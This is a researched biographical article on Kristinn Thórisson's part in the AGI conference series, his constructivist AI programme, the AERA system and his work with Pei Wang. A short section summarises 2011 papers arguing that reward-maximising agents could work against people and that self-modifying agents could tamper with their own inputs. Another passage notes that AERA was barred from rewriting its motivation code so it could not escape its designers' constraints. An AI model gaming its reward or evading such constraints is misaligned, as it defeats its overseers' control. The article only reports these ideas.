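# Kristinn R. Thórisson's role in the AGI conference series and the AGI research community

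## What are the AGI conferences, and what did Thórisson bring to them?

Kristinn R. Thórisson is an Icelandic computer scientist and a professor at Reykjavik University. Since 2009 he has published at the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) conferences, a small annual series for researchers who want to build machines that, like people, can learn and handle a wide range of tasks. He brought to the series the argument that engineers cannot write a general intelligence by hand, part by part, and should instead write a small starting program that builds the rest of itself. He calls this constructivist AI. To test this approach, he built a system called AERA with his Reykjavik colleague Eric Nivel and several European laboratories.

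### The conference series

The founders of the series thought AI research had drifted from its original aim. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, and Ben Goertzel, then at the company Novamente, give the history in the introduction to their 2012 book *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*. The field began in the mid-20th century with the hope of building "thinking machines". Ambitious attempts such as the General Problem Solver and the Fifth Generation computer project missed their goals, and most researchers turned to single problems and single mental functions.

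AGI researchers call that later work "narrow AI". *The Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, the website of the 2011 meeting (AGI-11), defines it as producing systems that show intelligence on specific, highly constrained tasks. In Muehlhauser's interview *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* (2014), Thórisson gave the chess computer Deep Blue, the robotic vacuum cleaner and IBM's Watson as examples, and disagreed with people who saw them as steps toward general intelligence. According to Wang and Goertzel, most AGI researchers believe that bundling special-purpose systems together cannot produce a general one. Though Wang and Goertzel are advocates of AGI, they also quote the opposite view from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, that the field gained rigor when it began to build on existing theories, theorems and experiments.

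The series grew out of a workshop that Goertzel and Wang organized in Washington on May 20 and 21, 2006. In the book that followed, *Advances in artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Wang (2007) conceded that nobody had yet written software with even roughly human-level general intelligence, but argued that the subject was fit for serious science. The first conference met at the University of Memphis on March 1–3, 2008. The dblp computer science bibliography's page, *Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, lists a meeting every year since, including Lugano in 2010, Oxford in 2012, Beijing in 2013 and Reykjavik in 2025. The AGI Society, the US nonprofit that runs the series, scheduled the nineteenth conference, AGI-26, for July 27–30, 2026 at San Francisco State University.

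The conferences are small. Each year's accepted papers fit in one volume of proceedings until 2025, when they took two. OpenAERA's *Publications*, a list on the AERA project's website, puts one paper on pages 306 to 316 of the 2020 volume and another on pages 286 to 295 of the 2023 volume. At roughly ten pages a paper, that comes to dozens of papers a year.

The conferences cover a wide range of subjects for so small a group. The AGI Society's call for papers for *AGI-26* lists topics from whole-system architectures, reasoning and reinforcement learning to robotics, emotion, evaluation and the philosophy of AI. The organizers explicitly welcome different interpretations of "AGI". They invite full papers of up to 15 pages and short communications of up to four, including position papers and preliminary results.

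### Thórisson's way into the series

Thórisson had by then spent many years building machines that converse. His doctoral thesis at MIT, *Communicative Humanoids* (1996), presented a computational model of the skills people use in face-to-face dialogue. A video from the same year shows Gandalf, the talking humanoid agent he built. He has worked since 2004 at Reykjavik University, where he co-founded the Center for Analysis and Design of Intelligent Agents. He also founded the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM), which he introduced in a public talk in May 2010.

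His first papers in the series date from AGI-09, held in Arlington, Virginia. He wrote all three with Nivel. Two are two pages long, and the third is a six-page paper on self-programming with Nivel as first author. One of the short papers, *Holistic Intelligence*, already contains much of what came later. It discusses what they call transversal functions, abilities that affect nearly everything a mind does, such as attention, learning and a sense of time.

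Thórisson and Nivel illustrate the point with a household robot that has to wash dishes, do laundry, cook and play with the cat. Separate skills for each job are not enough, because the cat may jump into the washing machine while the robot is cooking. The robot then has to notice, drop one task for another and judge how much time it has. They argue that this ability has to be in the design from the outset and that a programmer cannot add it later as one more module.

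### Constructivist AI

Thórisson made the full case in a 2009 keynote paper and then in *A New Constructivist AI*, his chapter in Wang and Goertzel's 2012 book. He calls the usual way of building AI "constructionist" because it puts the developer in the role of a construction worker. He rejects that approach and proposes "constructivist" AI, an easily confused term chosen with the psychologist Jean Piaget in mind.

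In *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* (2009), Thórisson argues against building AI systems by hand, starting with how researchers divide the work. They split the problem of intelligence into pieces small enough for a student or a small team to solve in a few years. This works only if someone can later join the solutions, and nothing guarantees that solutions developed separately will fit together. The risk is greatest where many different parts depend closely on one another. He compares this approach to trying to understand an ecosystem from one lake and three animal species.

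He then turns to systems he had worked on himself, including an architecture that let Honda's ASIMO robot play board games with children and an artificial radio host that learned, while talking to people, to avoid interruptions and awkward pauses. His group's systems of this kind had more than 80 modules, most of them a few pages of code. A method he had developed with colleagues over a decade made such systems easier to enlarge, but by his estimate the gain over standard practice was at best linear. Programmers had fixed each module's inputs and outputs, so the modules could not reorganize themselves, and system-wide learning was impossible.

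This evidence is only suggestive. Thórisson admits in a footnote that because he relies on two of his own systems, critics could say his conclusions apply only to those systems. He argues by analogy with other complicated engineering that because these designs stopped scaling, all hand-built designs will too.

His alternative is to have the designer write a "seed" and let the system grow from it. A seed is a small amount of code and knowledge that gives the system some top-level goals, which he calls drives, and enough understanding of its own senses and actions to begin learning. Thórisson's *Machines with Autonomy & General Intelligence* (2017) compares the drives to those for survival and reproduction that evolution gave living things. The system has to acquire everything else while running, by writing new code for itself. He told Muehlhauser that the pieces of code should be "pee-wee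 size", so small that the time each takes to run is predictable, and that the programming language has to represent time at its core. In the same interview, he said his collaboration with Nivel led him to realize that his older method could not be extended to do this.

In 2010, the blog Conscious Entities remarked that Thórisson had listed features he thought important, temporal grounding first, but had not yet given a detailed plan.

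Neural networks fit the scheme awkwardly because they get their abilities from training rather than from hand-written code. In 2014 Thórisson still classed every existing approach as constructionist, including the "sub-symbolic" ones, and pointed to the work that machine learning left to designers, such as picking tasks and defining inputs and outputs. He later also objected that networks that depend on statistics alone cannot reliably separate causal connections from spurious correlations, according to IIIM's page on a *Computer Weekly* article. The progress of trained networks since 2009 weakens his claim that self-constructing systems are the only alternative to hand-assembled modules, but not his case against those modules.

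### AERA and the interview test

AERA stands for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. Its parts produce further parts (autocatalytic), its behavior comes from its own operation and goals (endogenous), and it can inspect its own structure (reflective). The main account is a technical report, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues' *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), with thirteen authors from seven institutions and Nivel as the first of them. A twelve-page version appeared at AGI-14. AERA extends itself roughly as follows:

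1. It records each observation as a fact, with a likelihood between 0 and 1 and the interval of time in which the fact held.
2. It applies "models" to these facts. A model is a small piece of code that links one pattern to another. Run forward, it yields a prediction; run backward, it turns a goal into a subgoal.
3. When a prediction fails, or a goal succeeds unexpectedly, AERA generates new models that might account for the surprise.
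4. A new model starts with a low reliability rating, so it changes little until evidence builds up. AERA deletes models that perform badly.

AERA allocates computing time first to the most valuable goals and the most useful predictions, and this scheduling serves as its attention mechanism. The designers barred AERA from rewriting one part of itself, the code that manages its motivations, because doing so could let it escape the constraints they set.

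The report contrasts this with the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by co-author Jürgen Schmidhuber that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. AERA instead tries changes out and keeps what works, which takes far less computation but gives no guarantee. The authors concede that AERA's rewrites would be useless in a deceptive environment or with too little input.

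The demonstration came from HUMANOBS, a project that received a 2 million euro grant from the European Union in 2009, according to IIIM. Two people held a mock television interview through a kind of video conference, each seeing the other as an animated figure across a desk with objects on it. An AERA-based agent called S1 observed them and then took the place of one or the other. S1 received the coordinates of labeled body parts from motion trackers rather than interpreting camera images, along with time-stamped words from a commercial speech recognizer and measurements of pitch and silence.

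The seed was a few pages of code. For the simpler experiment, it contained four commands (move hand, grab, release, point at) and categories for the input, such as object type, color and the speaker's role. It also contained models of what the commands do, such as that grabbing links the hand to an object, and a few goals, including one to please the interviewer, which the designers defined as getting a "thank you" or a new question. For the harder experiment, they added models that rewarded the interviewee for speaking and the interviewer for getting the interviewee to speak.

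| | Moving blocks | Recycling interview |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Three cubes and two spheres, red or blue | Can, two bottles, box, newspaper, wooden cube |
| Speech | Fixed sentence fragments, interviewer only | 100-word vocabulary, both people |
| Observation | About 2.5 minutes, 17 turns | About 20 hours, 8,000 turns |
| S1's recorded performance | About 10 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Errors found | None | None |

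In the block task, S1 learned that it could move an object by grabbing it and then moving its hand, or get the other person to move it by asking. It also learned that "there" goes with a pointing gesture, and what "it" refers to. In the recycling interview, S1 asked and answered questions about materials in full sentences, with gestures, as either interviewer or interviewee.

The researchers checked the videos for mistakes and used a statistical analysis to find sequences of events that recurred with similar timing. They compared three conditions: two humans, S1 as interviewer, and S1 as interviewee. One such sequence, of 49 events, appeared in all three and covered 77% of the combined time. The human pairs showed somewhat more complex patterns. S1 took turns slightly more slowly than people do, but its pace was closer to theirs than Gandalf's had been.

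The best evidence that S1 had done more than memorize is its response to a situation it had never encountered. S1 had seen the interviewer cut in as the time limit approached. When S1 was interviewing, the human deliberately gave overlong answers to the first questions, and S1 interrupted because it predicted that the interview would overrun.

The zero error counts are less impressive than they look. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues' *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language* (2014) explains that, for the recycling interview, S1 kept observing until it could perform either role without mistakes. Its error-free performance afterward is therefore partly a result of the procedure, and the informative figure is the 20 hours of observation it needed. S1 watched two of its own developers, then talked with one of them. The developers made no serious speech errors, and a filter reduced the speech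 recognizer's output to the 100 permitted words. The authors acknowledge that incorrect language would have pushed the observation time well above 20 hours.

The test also doesn't show how much S1 understood. S1 discussed the same objects and subject it had observed, so it could have answered correctly about glass or aluminum by using learned sentence patterns at the right moments, without understanding recycling. It was compared with a human pair, but not with another learning system on the same task. IIIM presented S1 as the first system to learn a complex task by observation "entirely without guidance or supervision", which is too strong because its designers had told it what counts as success.

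The authors were more careful about generality. AERA at that stage learned only when something unexpected happened, so it had trouble with hidden causes, and it could not set up its own experiments to fill gaps in its knowledge. They also wrote that to demonstrate self-improvement in general, they would have to show that the method scales, and that their work was still too recent to support such a claim.

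## What has he done as organizer, editor and board member?

In 2011, two years after his first papers in the series, Thórisson helped run the fourth AGI conference and joined the first board of the AGI Society. He has since edited a second volume of conference proceedings and two issues of the society's journal, and become editor-in-chief of another journal.

| Date | Where | Post |
|---|---|---|
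| August 2011 | AGI-11, Mountain View | Program chair, proceedings editor and workshop organizer |
| September 2011 | AGI Society | Member of the first board; also a director in September 2026 |
| December 2012 | *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* | Co-editor, issue on self-programming |
| 2013 | AGI-13, Beijing | Tutorial and workshop chair |
| March 2020 | *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* | Co-editor, issue on defining AI |
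| August 2024 | AGI-24, Seattle | Proceedings editor |
| By September 2024 | *AI Perspectives & Advances* | Editor-in-chief; still in post in November 2025 |
| August 2025 | AGI-25, Reykjavik | Keynote speaker |

### AGI-11

Google hosted AGI-11 at its headquarters in Mountain View, California, on August 3–6, 2011. The proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011), list Thórisson and Jürgen Schmidhuber as program chairs and Moshe Looks of Google as conference chair. Before the conference, IIIM announced that Thórisson was "chairing" it, which is only roughly right, because a program chair is responsible for the papers rather than the whole event.

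The conference received 103 submissions and accepted 28 as full papers and 26 as short ones. The editors give an acceptance rate of 27%, which counts only the full papers; with the short papers included, it was just over half. dblp's *4. AGI 2011* lists 27 long papers and 24 short ones, three fewer in total than the preface reports, perhaps because some authors withdrew. Thórisson says on his homepage that the book was among the top 25% most downloaded in Springer's 2012 e-book collection.

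He shared the choice of papers with anonymous reviewers and a program committee of about 60 members. Under the AGI Conference call for papers, the reviewers assessed quality, and the committee decided which accepted papers would be talks and which would be posters. The committee included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind the year before. It also included seven people from IDSIA, Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, and several of Thórisson's collaborators, including Nivel. Peter Norvig gave one of the keynotes. Wang and Goertzel later quoted the case against their own view from a textbook he co-wrote.

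Schmidhuber co-wrote six of the papers in the volume, including one on fast deep neural networks for vision, an approach that Thórisson classed as constructionist. Thórisson co-wrote one, on learning problem-solving skills from demonstrations.

### The safety papers of 2011

The volume also contains several early papers on how a very capable AI system could go wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* that no simple rule captures what people value, so a safe system would have to learn human values in detail. Daniel Dewey argued in *Learning What to Value* that a powerful agent built to maximize a reward signal would often work against people. Dewey proposed agents that start out unsure of what is valuable and learn it from evidence. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued in *Delusion, Survival,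 and Intelligent Agents* that most kinds of agents able to tamper with their own inputs would feed themselves pleasing data instead of acting on the world.

Schmidhuber and colleagues' volume opens with another paper by Orseau and Ring, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*. The paper starts from AIXI, an idealized agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable universe that fits its experience, weights each by a prior probability, and picks the action with the highest expected value. Standard treatments put such an agent outside its environment, where nothing can affect its code. Orseau and Ring instead consider agents that can rewrite their own code, in an environment that can read it.

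Orseau and Ring then put a dilemma, the "Simpleton Gambit", to four kinds of agent: reward-seeking, goal-seeking, prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking. In the human version, a scientist you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy forever but leave you "as intelligent as a stone". They argued that most of their agents would accept the equivalent offer. They did not formally prove these results, because proofs would have taken much more formalism and space.

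Thórisson and the other editors accepted these papers as worth discussing, not necessarily as correct. They could hardly have agreed with everything in the volume, which also includes Mark Waser's *Rational Universal Benevolence*, subtitled "Simpler, Safer, and Wiser" than "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for his own program. Thórisson seems not to share Yudkowsky's alarm. His homepage directs readers who worry that AI will destroy humanity to an "entertaining" essay by Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who is skeptical of such fears.

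### From a workshop to a journal issue

Thórisson had more control over a half-day workshop on self-programming at AGI-11 on August 4, which he organized with Wang and IIIM's Deon Garrett. IIIM's *Artificial General Intelligence 2011 (AGI-11) Workshop* lists seven papers followed by a 90-minute panel discussion. Goertzel asked whether self-programming differs from ordinary learning. Others spoke about imitation, creativity and searching through possible programs. According to IIIM's *Summary of Workshop on Self-Programming, 2011*, the participants also discussed whether self-programming might help a system reach human-level intelligence, or whether a system might need that intelligence before it could make good use of self-programming.

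The organizers had said they would look into a journal issue on the subject, and it came out in December 2012 in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, which the AGI Society publishes. Thórisson, Nivel, Wang and Ricardo Sanz, a control engineer in Madrid, edited it. In their call for papers, posted by IIIM, they welcomed any theoretical or technical approach but recommended "constructivist methods" as a promising replacement for designing systems from the top down. The issue is therefore better evidence of Thórisson's views than the AGI-11 proceedings are.

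In their editorial, Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012), in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, offer a working definition. A system starts with a finite set of actions that it can carry out. Given a goal, it combines some of them into a program that it expects to achieve the goal. The designer supplies the principles for building programs, and the system works out the details from experience while it runs. The editors distinguish three levels:

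1. At level one, the system writes programs using only the actions it started with.
2. At level two, it can also create new basic actions.
3. At level three, it can also change the principles by which it writes programs and creates actions.

The editors warn that each added level makes a system more flexible but less stable and harder to analyze. They also concede that self-programming is not an advantage in itself, because a system that can change itself has more ways to fail. Without good principles to guide the changes, it may well do worse than an ordinary program.

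Their definition excludes much of machine learning because, in their view, an algorithm that only adjusts a program's parameters has not composed a program out of actions. Reinforcement learning qualifies, since it produces a policy, a rule for what to do in each state.

The editorial then compares seven approaches on seven questions, including whether a system can use a finished program as a building block in another, whether the goals it derives can become independent of the goals it was given, and whether it assumes unlimited time and memory. Only NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) and the approach behind Ikon Flux, an earlier system of Nivel's, match on all seven questions. Wang designed NARS to work with too little knowledge and too few resources.

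The match suggests that the two groups had similar assumptions. But the editors chose the questions, and two of the editors had designed the systems that matched, so the comparison, which contains no experiments, is not an independent test of which approach is better. The editors treat the questions as matters of degree rather than as pass-or-fail requirements.

### The AGI Society and later journal work

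The AGI Society formed its first board in September 2011, a month after AGI-11. The society's *Governance* page lists eight members, with Goertzel as chair and Wang as vice chair. Thórisson was a member but held no office, though his homepage describes him as a co-founder of the society. In September 2026 he was one of six directors on the society's *Leadership & Board* page, all from the original eight. Looks and Itamar Arel, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, had left.

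The directors govern the society, while an executive team handles daily business. Thórisson was on the board at both dates, which suggests a long commitment but doesn't show what part he played in any particular decision.

He also did smaller jobs for the conferences, such as being in charge of tutorials and workshops at AGI-13 in Beijing, which Wang chaired. The AGI Conference's *Committees* page for that year lists Nivel on the program committee, but not Thórisson.

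He sits on the editorial board of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, and in 2020 he helped edit another special issue with Dagmar Monett, a computer scientist in Berlin, and Colin Lewis. *Special Issue "On Defining Artificial Intelligence"* (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) contains commentaries on Wang's definition of intelligence, which centers on adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources, and Wang's reply. Wang was the journal's chief editor, so there was good reason to have others edit a debate about his work.

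The issue is 100 pages long and has more than 20 contributors besides the editors. Some, such as Joscha Bach, were regulars at the AGI conferences. Others were known for work in other parts of AI, including Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, Tomáš Mikolov, known for neural language models, and Roger Schank, who had worked on language understanding since the 1960s. Of all the projects Thórisson edited for the AGI community, this one drew most visibly on outside researchers. François Chollet, another contributor, gave a keynote at AGI-24, and Sutton gave one at AGI-25, though the issue did not necessarily lead to the invitations.

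Thórisson's largest editorial post is outside the AGI Society, at the journal *AI Perspectives & Advances*. The journal began as *AI Perspectives*, with Kirchner, a roboticist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, as editor-in-chief (Kirchner, 2019). By September 2024 it had its new name and Thórisson was in charge. It covers the use of AI across many fields, from industry to the humanities, rather than AGI in particular.

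Many of the people who help Thórisson run *AI Perspectives & Advances* come from AGI research. Its editorial board has 16 members, including Wang, Bach, Nivel, Sanz and Bas Steunebrink, who had worked on AGI-11 as a member of Schmidhuber's laboratory. The honorary adviser, the philosopher Aaron Sloman, was a keynote speaker at AGI-11 and contributed to the 2020 issue.

### AGI-24 and its prizes

Thórisson edited a second proceedings volume with Peter Isaev and Arash Sheikhlar, this one for AGI-24, which met at the University of Washington in Seattle on August 13–16, 2024. According to the AGI Conference page for that year, the conference accepted 25 of 55 submissions (45%). The volume's theme was "Understanding Artificial General Intelligence", and its topics included thought, meaning, reasoning and autonomy. This is close to Thórisson's research on how machines come to understand things.

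The papers cover a wider range of topics. Those dblp lists for *17th AGI 2024* include a study of the inner workings of a language model trained on chess, a paper on creativity in generative AI, several on NARS, and others on category theory, alignment and care robots. Thórisson co-wrote three of the 25 papers.

Two of those three won prizes. AGI-24 gave four in all:

| Prize | Amount | Winners |
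|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil Prize, best AGI paper | $1,250 | Sheikhlar and Thórisson |
| AGI Society Prize, best paper | $1,000 | Leonard Eberding, Jeff Thompson and Thórisson |
| Springer Prize, best paper | $1,000 | James Oswald, Thomas Ferguson and Selmer Bringsjord |
| OpenCog Foundation, best student paper | $250 | Michael Timothy Bennett |

Two of the volume's three editors wrote the Kurzweil Prize paper, which is about using analogy to extend causal knowledge to new situations. Neither the conference page nor the AGI Society's *AGI-24 Conference Award Winners* identifies the judges or explains how they chose, so it is unclear whether the editors had any part in the decision. The overlap alone is no reason to think they did. In a field this small, editors often submit papers to the volumes they edit, as Schmidhuber did in 2011.

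### Reykjavik and after

The next conference, AGI-25, was held on August 10–13, 2025, at Reykjavik University, where Thórisson is a professor. The AGI Conference page for that year lists him among twelve keynote speakers. IceNews' *World's leading Artificial General Intelligence conference to be held in Reykjavík* (2025) names the AGI Society as the organizer and Matthew Iklé, the society's treasurer, as conference chair. Neither source names a local organizer. Thórisson may well have helped bring the conference to Reykjavik, but that is an inference from his professorship and his position as a director of the society.

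Iklé, Anton Kolonin and Bennett edited the 2025 proceedings without Thórisson, according to dblp's *18th AGI 2025*. The volume includes a paper he co-wrote. As of May 2026, the AGI Conference home page for AGI-26 mentioned him only as one of the previous year's keynote speakers.

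## What did he work out with Pei Wang and other colleagues?

Pei Wang shared organizing and editing work with Thórisson and supplied the definition of intelligence that Thórisson's group uses. Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Under this definition, a program that has every fact it needs and unlimited time is only carrying out a correct procedure, however hard the problem looks to a person.

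### NARS and AERA

Stone (2020) notes in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* that Wang argues for the definition and his own system, NARS, together. Latapie, Kilic and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* that the definition requires a machine to work in real time, accept new input at any moment, and operate with a fixed amount of processing power and storage.

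NARS stores its knowledge as statements in a formal language, Narsese. Each statement has a frequency, the share of the evidence that supports it, and a confidence, which grows with the amount of evidence. If NARS has evidence about four cups, three of them fragile, it gives "cups are fragile" a frequency of 0.75 and a modest confidence. After 400 cups, 300 of them fragile, the frequency is the same but the confidence is much higher. Wang calls the system "non-axiomatic" because any statement can be revised.

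AERA's developers adopted Wang's definition but built something quite different. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2019), in *Cumulative Learning*, describe both systems, and Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues (2013), in *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*, add detail on AERA:

| | NARS | AERA |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of knowledge | A statement with a frequency and a confidence | A small executable model linking one pattern to another |
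| Input | Anything its language can express | Any digital data, but the seed needs a drive that refers to something observable |
| Revision | Weighs all the accumulated evidence, some of it more heavily | Adjusts a model's confidence after each prediction; disables a model that fails in one context, deletes one that fails in all |
| Saving time | Lowers the priority of less useful items | Compiles reliable chains of models into faster code |
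| Saving memory | Removes items altogether | Replaces specific values with variables and ranges, so that one model does the work of several |

Wang and Thórisson differ mostly in where they start. Wang starts from logic and asks what a reasoner may conclude, on any subject, from the evidence it has, while Thórisson starts from a physical world that changes while the machine acts in it. *Cumulative Learning With Causal Relational Models* (Thórisson and Talbot, 2018) describes an environment as a set of variables whose values change over time, along with the relations between them, including causal ones. NARS can also represent a causal claim, but it weighs the claim like any other statement. AERA also extends its own program, while NARS keeps the rules of inference that Wang wrote.

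It isn't clear whether AERA or NARS learns better. *Autonomous Cumulative Transfer Learning*, a paper from Thórisson's circle, named them as the two systems that had demonstrated the kind of learning it discussed, but said that an analysis of how they transfer knowledge "remains to be done".

### What to take from AI and cognitive science

In 2014 Thórisson and Wang wrote a position paper, *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, with Bas Steunebrink of Schmidhuber's laboratory. They presented it at AGI-14, in what the AGI Conference describes as its first session specifically on cognitive science. In the paper, they extend the AGI founders' complaint about AI to cognitive science, which they argue has narrowed from minds in general to human psychology. They want to keep the original aim of both fields.

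They reject the usual way of stating a problem in AI, which they associate with the vision scientist David Marr. The researcher first specifies a function from inputs to desired outputs, then finds an algorithm that computes it, then implements the algorithm. Unlike a person, a system built this way handles the same problem in the same way every time, whatever has happened to it in between. They propose instead that a system should solve a problem in many small steps, each fixed in advance, and choose and link the steps while it runs, according to its situation and its past. This proposal combines Thórisson's "pee-wee size" pieces of code with Wang's "case-by-case problem solving", ideas the two men had each presented at AGI-09.

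They apply the same objection to machine learning. They write that a learning algorithm that follows a repeatable procedure "can never lead to" the continuous, ever-expanding learning of a developing human. Researchers had begun to study online learning, transfer learning and lifelong learning as separate topics. Wang and colleagues think these would combine on their own once learning depended on the system's whole history, and that studying them separately makes the problem harder.

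They make nearly the opposite complaint about cognitive science, that it stays too close to human detail. Knowing that people do something is of little use to a designer without a reason why any intelligent system should do it. Some human habits may be accidents of evolution. Others that psychologists classify as biases may be sensible for a reasoner short of time and information, in which case the idealized logic or probability theory used to judge them is the wrong standard. They want a theory of general intelligence that describes how people think and also specifies how intelligent computers should work.

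The paper contains no experiments, and its argument about algorithms is weaker than it looks. Any computer program, including NARS, follows an algorithm if its stored memory counts as part of the input. The paper anticipates this objection and replies that one could then say the system uses a new algorithm each time. But that only distinguishes systems that carry their history forward from those that do not, which does not rule out a conventional learner with a good memory.

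### Cumulative learning

Five years later, Wang and Thórisson responded to the complaint about scattered research topics by defining cumulative learning, working with Xiang Li of Temple University and Thórisson's student Jordi Bieger. Their paper, which was in the poster session at AGI-19, describes a cumulative learner as one that keeps its knowledge in one unified body and continually merges new information from many contexts into it. A single system must have all the abilities involved and keep them throughout its life.

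The authors announce 14 dimensions on which learners differ, though their list has 15:

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| **Memory** | |
| Storage | Keeping the relevant parts of experience |
| Remembrance | Bringing the right knowledge to a task |
| Forgettance | Removing the least useful knowledge when necessary |
| Compression | Tidying knowledge, for example to save space or make it more general |
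| Old-new unification | Fitting new information together with old, so that the whole is more coherent |
| Defeasibility | Replacing worse knowledge with better |
| **Timing** | |
| Concurrent capacity | How many things the system can learn at once |
| Consecutive capacity | How many things it can learn one after another |
| Granularity of intake | How finely divided in time its acceptance of information is |
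| Granularity of unification | How finely divided in time its merging of new with old is |
| **Generality** | |
| Data flexibility | What kinds of data it can accept |
| Knowledge flexibility | What kinds of knowledge it can put to use |
| Knowledge transfer | Using knowledge gained for one purpose for another |
| Learning to learn | Using knowledge to get better at learning |
| Inverse defeasibility | Improving existing knowledge with new information, even when the two are only loosely related |

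Suppose a robot has learned tennis and now faces squash. Thórisson and colleagues ask whether squash is a separate task, since playing tennis against a child already differs from playing against Roger Federer. Much research on transfer assumes that someone tells the learner when a new task starts, but nobody tells this robot. It expects the squash ball to bounce as high as a tennis ball, but the squash ball bounces lower.

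If engineers simply train a tennis-playing neural network on squash, the new training may overwrite what it knew about tennis, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. They can freeze the old knowledge or keep retraining on the tennis data, but both remedies use more space or time as tasks accumulate. A cumulative learner would keep what the games have in common, such as how to meet a moving ball with a racket, and attach conditions to the rest, such as which kind of ball bounces high. Its knowledge of tennis would give it an advantage when it started squash (knowledge transfer). Squash might also improve its tennis, for example by teaching it something about spin from the way balls come off a wall (inverse defeasibility).

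Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2021) ran a much simpler test of the same kind in *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format*. They used the cart-pole task, in which a program balances a pole by moving the cart beneath it. They let several learners master the task, changed its settings, and then changed them back. Most learners never got back to their original level after the first change, and did even worse when the original task returned. They reported that only NARS performed about as well at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that NARS keeps what it has learned, at least on one small control problem, but it isn't evidence that NARS learns well, since a learner that was mediocre throughout could show the same retention.

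### From theory to shop shelves

The networking company Cisco tried to put these ideas to practical use. Thórisson's institute, IIIM, says Cisco funded it to develop AI that can explain its decisions. In *A Metamodel and Framework For AGI*, Latapie and Kilic (2020) wrote that their team at Cisco was collaborating with the developers of NARS, AERA and OpenCog, another AGI system. A longer version the next year had ten authors, including Wang and Thórisson.

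The experiment in both versions uses NARS to identify shelves and products in a shop. Ordinary image-processing software finds rectangles in a camera picture and records whether one is inside, above or aligned with another. NARS then has to classify each rectangle as a shelf, a product or something else, using four rules written by people. One rule is that a rectangle aligned with a shelf can be a shelf too.

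A scene with 152 rectangles produced 1,478 lines of Narsese, often contradictory, and NARS's overall accuracy was only 46.3%. The researchers then added an attention mechanism that gave NARS one neighborhood of rectangles at a time and combined the answers, preferring those with higher frequency and confidence. Accuracy rose to 94.7%.

The improvement is less dramatic than it seems. Products made up 107 of the 152 rectangles, so a program that labeled every rectangle a product would have scored 70% on that scene. Latapie and colleagues did not compare their system with a neural network on the same pictures. They present the framework as a way to achieve cumulative learning, but the shelf test cannot show this because it has no second task. It is also unclear what Wang and Thórisson contributed to the experiment, because the two Cisco researchers had already published the same accuracy figures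 without them.

Ethosight, a later Cisco system, went further toward combining the two traditions. It uses reasoning to improve what neural networks recognize in video, and refines its analysis as it processes more footage. In an announcement reproduced in *All posts by Kristinn Thorisson*, IIIM calls it possibly the first system of its kind to demonstrate cumulative learning. That claim does not fit easily with the earlier statements about NARS and AERA, or with the idea that neural networks are the wrong place to start.

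### Why a limited machine should explore

Thórisson's work with Schmidhuber's group starts from the same definition by Wang. Their paper on resource-bounded machines won a Kurzweil Prize at AGI-13, and IIIM describes Thórisson as a two-time recipient of the award. Steunebrink and colleagues complain that many theories of intelligence ignore the resources that intelligence requires. AIXI, the idealized agent that Orseau and Ring had started from at AGI-11, makes the best possible decisions in theory, but no computer can run it.

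The authors say that every real machine has limited energy, time and input. Input is limited because a machine can't observe the whole world at once and has to choose where to look. Using less energy makes a machine efficient, and using less time makes it effective. To "use less" input means to compress it by finding regularities that allow a shorter description, which they equate with learning.

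A machine can't store everything it observes, and if it stores nothing it can only react, so it has to compress its observations by finding regularities. Those regularities let it do later tasks with less energy and time. It doesn't know what those tasks will be, but if the world is regular, what it discovers now has a fair chance of being useful then. A machine with spare time therefore has a reason to be curious and look for regularities before anyone asks it to.

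Schmidhuber had already given this drive a mathematical form. If L(t) is the number of bits the machine needs at time t to describe some input, the input's "interestingness" is proportional to −dL/dt, the rate at which the description is getting shorter. The machine is rewarded for input it is still figuring out, and gets no reward for pure noise or for patterns it has already mastered, because their descriptions aren't getting shorter.

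A system can save resources through practice as well as knowledge. A person who has just learned to tie shoelaces may take ten seconds to do it, and later only three, without knowing anything new. AERA does something similar by finding chains of models that have proved useful and reliable and compiling them into faster code. The authors suggest that a machine should work when it has goals to meet, play (explore under supervision) when it has none, and "dream" when nobody can watch it, disconnected from the world while it processes stored events and compiles its skills.

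The argument depends on the machine having future tasks that could benefit from what it learns. Exploration uses the same energy and time that it is meant to save, so a machine near the end of its working life, or one that will only ever do a single job, has little reason to be curious. The authors also assumed that the environment is not too hostile. They had not built any of this into AERA, but they proposed that it could find things to explore by looking for models whose confidence was changing quickly and testing those. They conceded that searching for such models takes time too.

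### The challenge from large language models

All this work is based on the claim that general intelligence needs methods unlike those of mainstream machine learning. Thórisson had been saying this for years when *Computer Weekly* interviewed him, and IIIM reports that he argued it again in a 2022 paper with Henry Minsky, co-founder of Leela AI. After a commission advised the US Congress in November 2024 to fund a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, Thórisson replied that the original project was based on a tested theory of physics, and that the new one would never work without a proper theory of intelligence.

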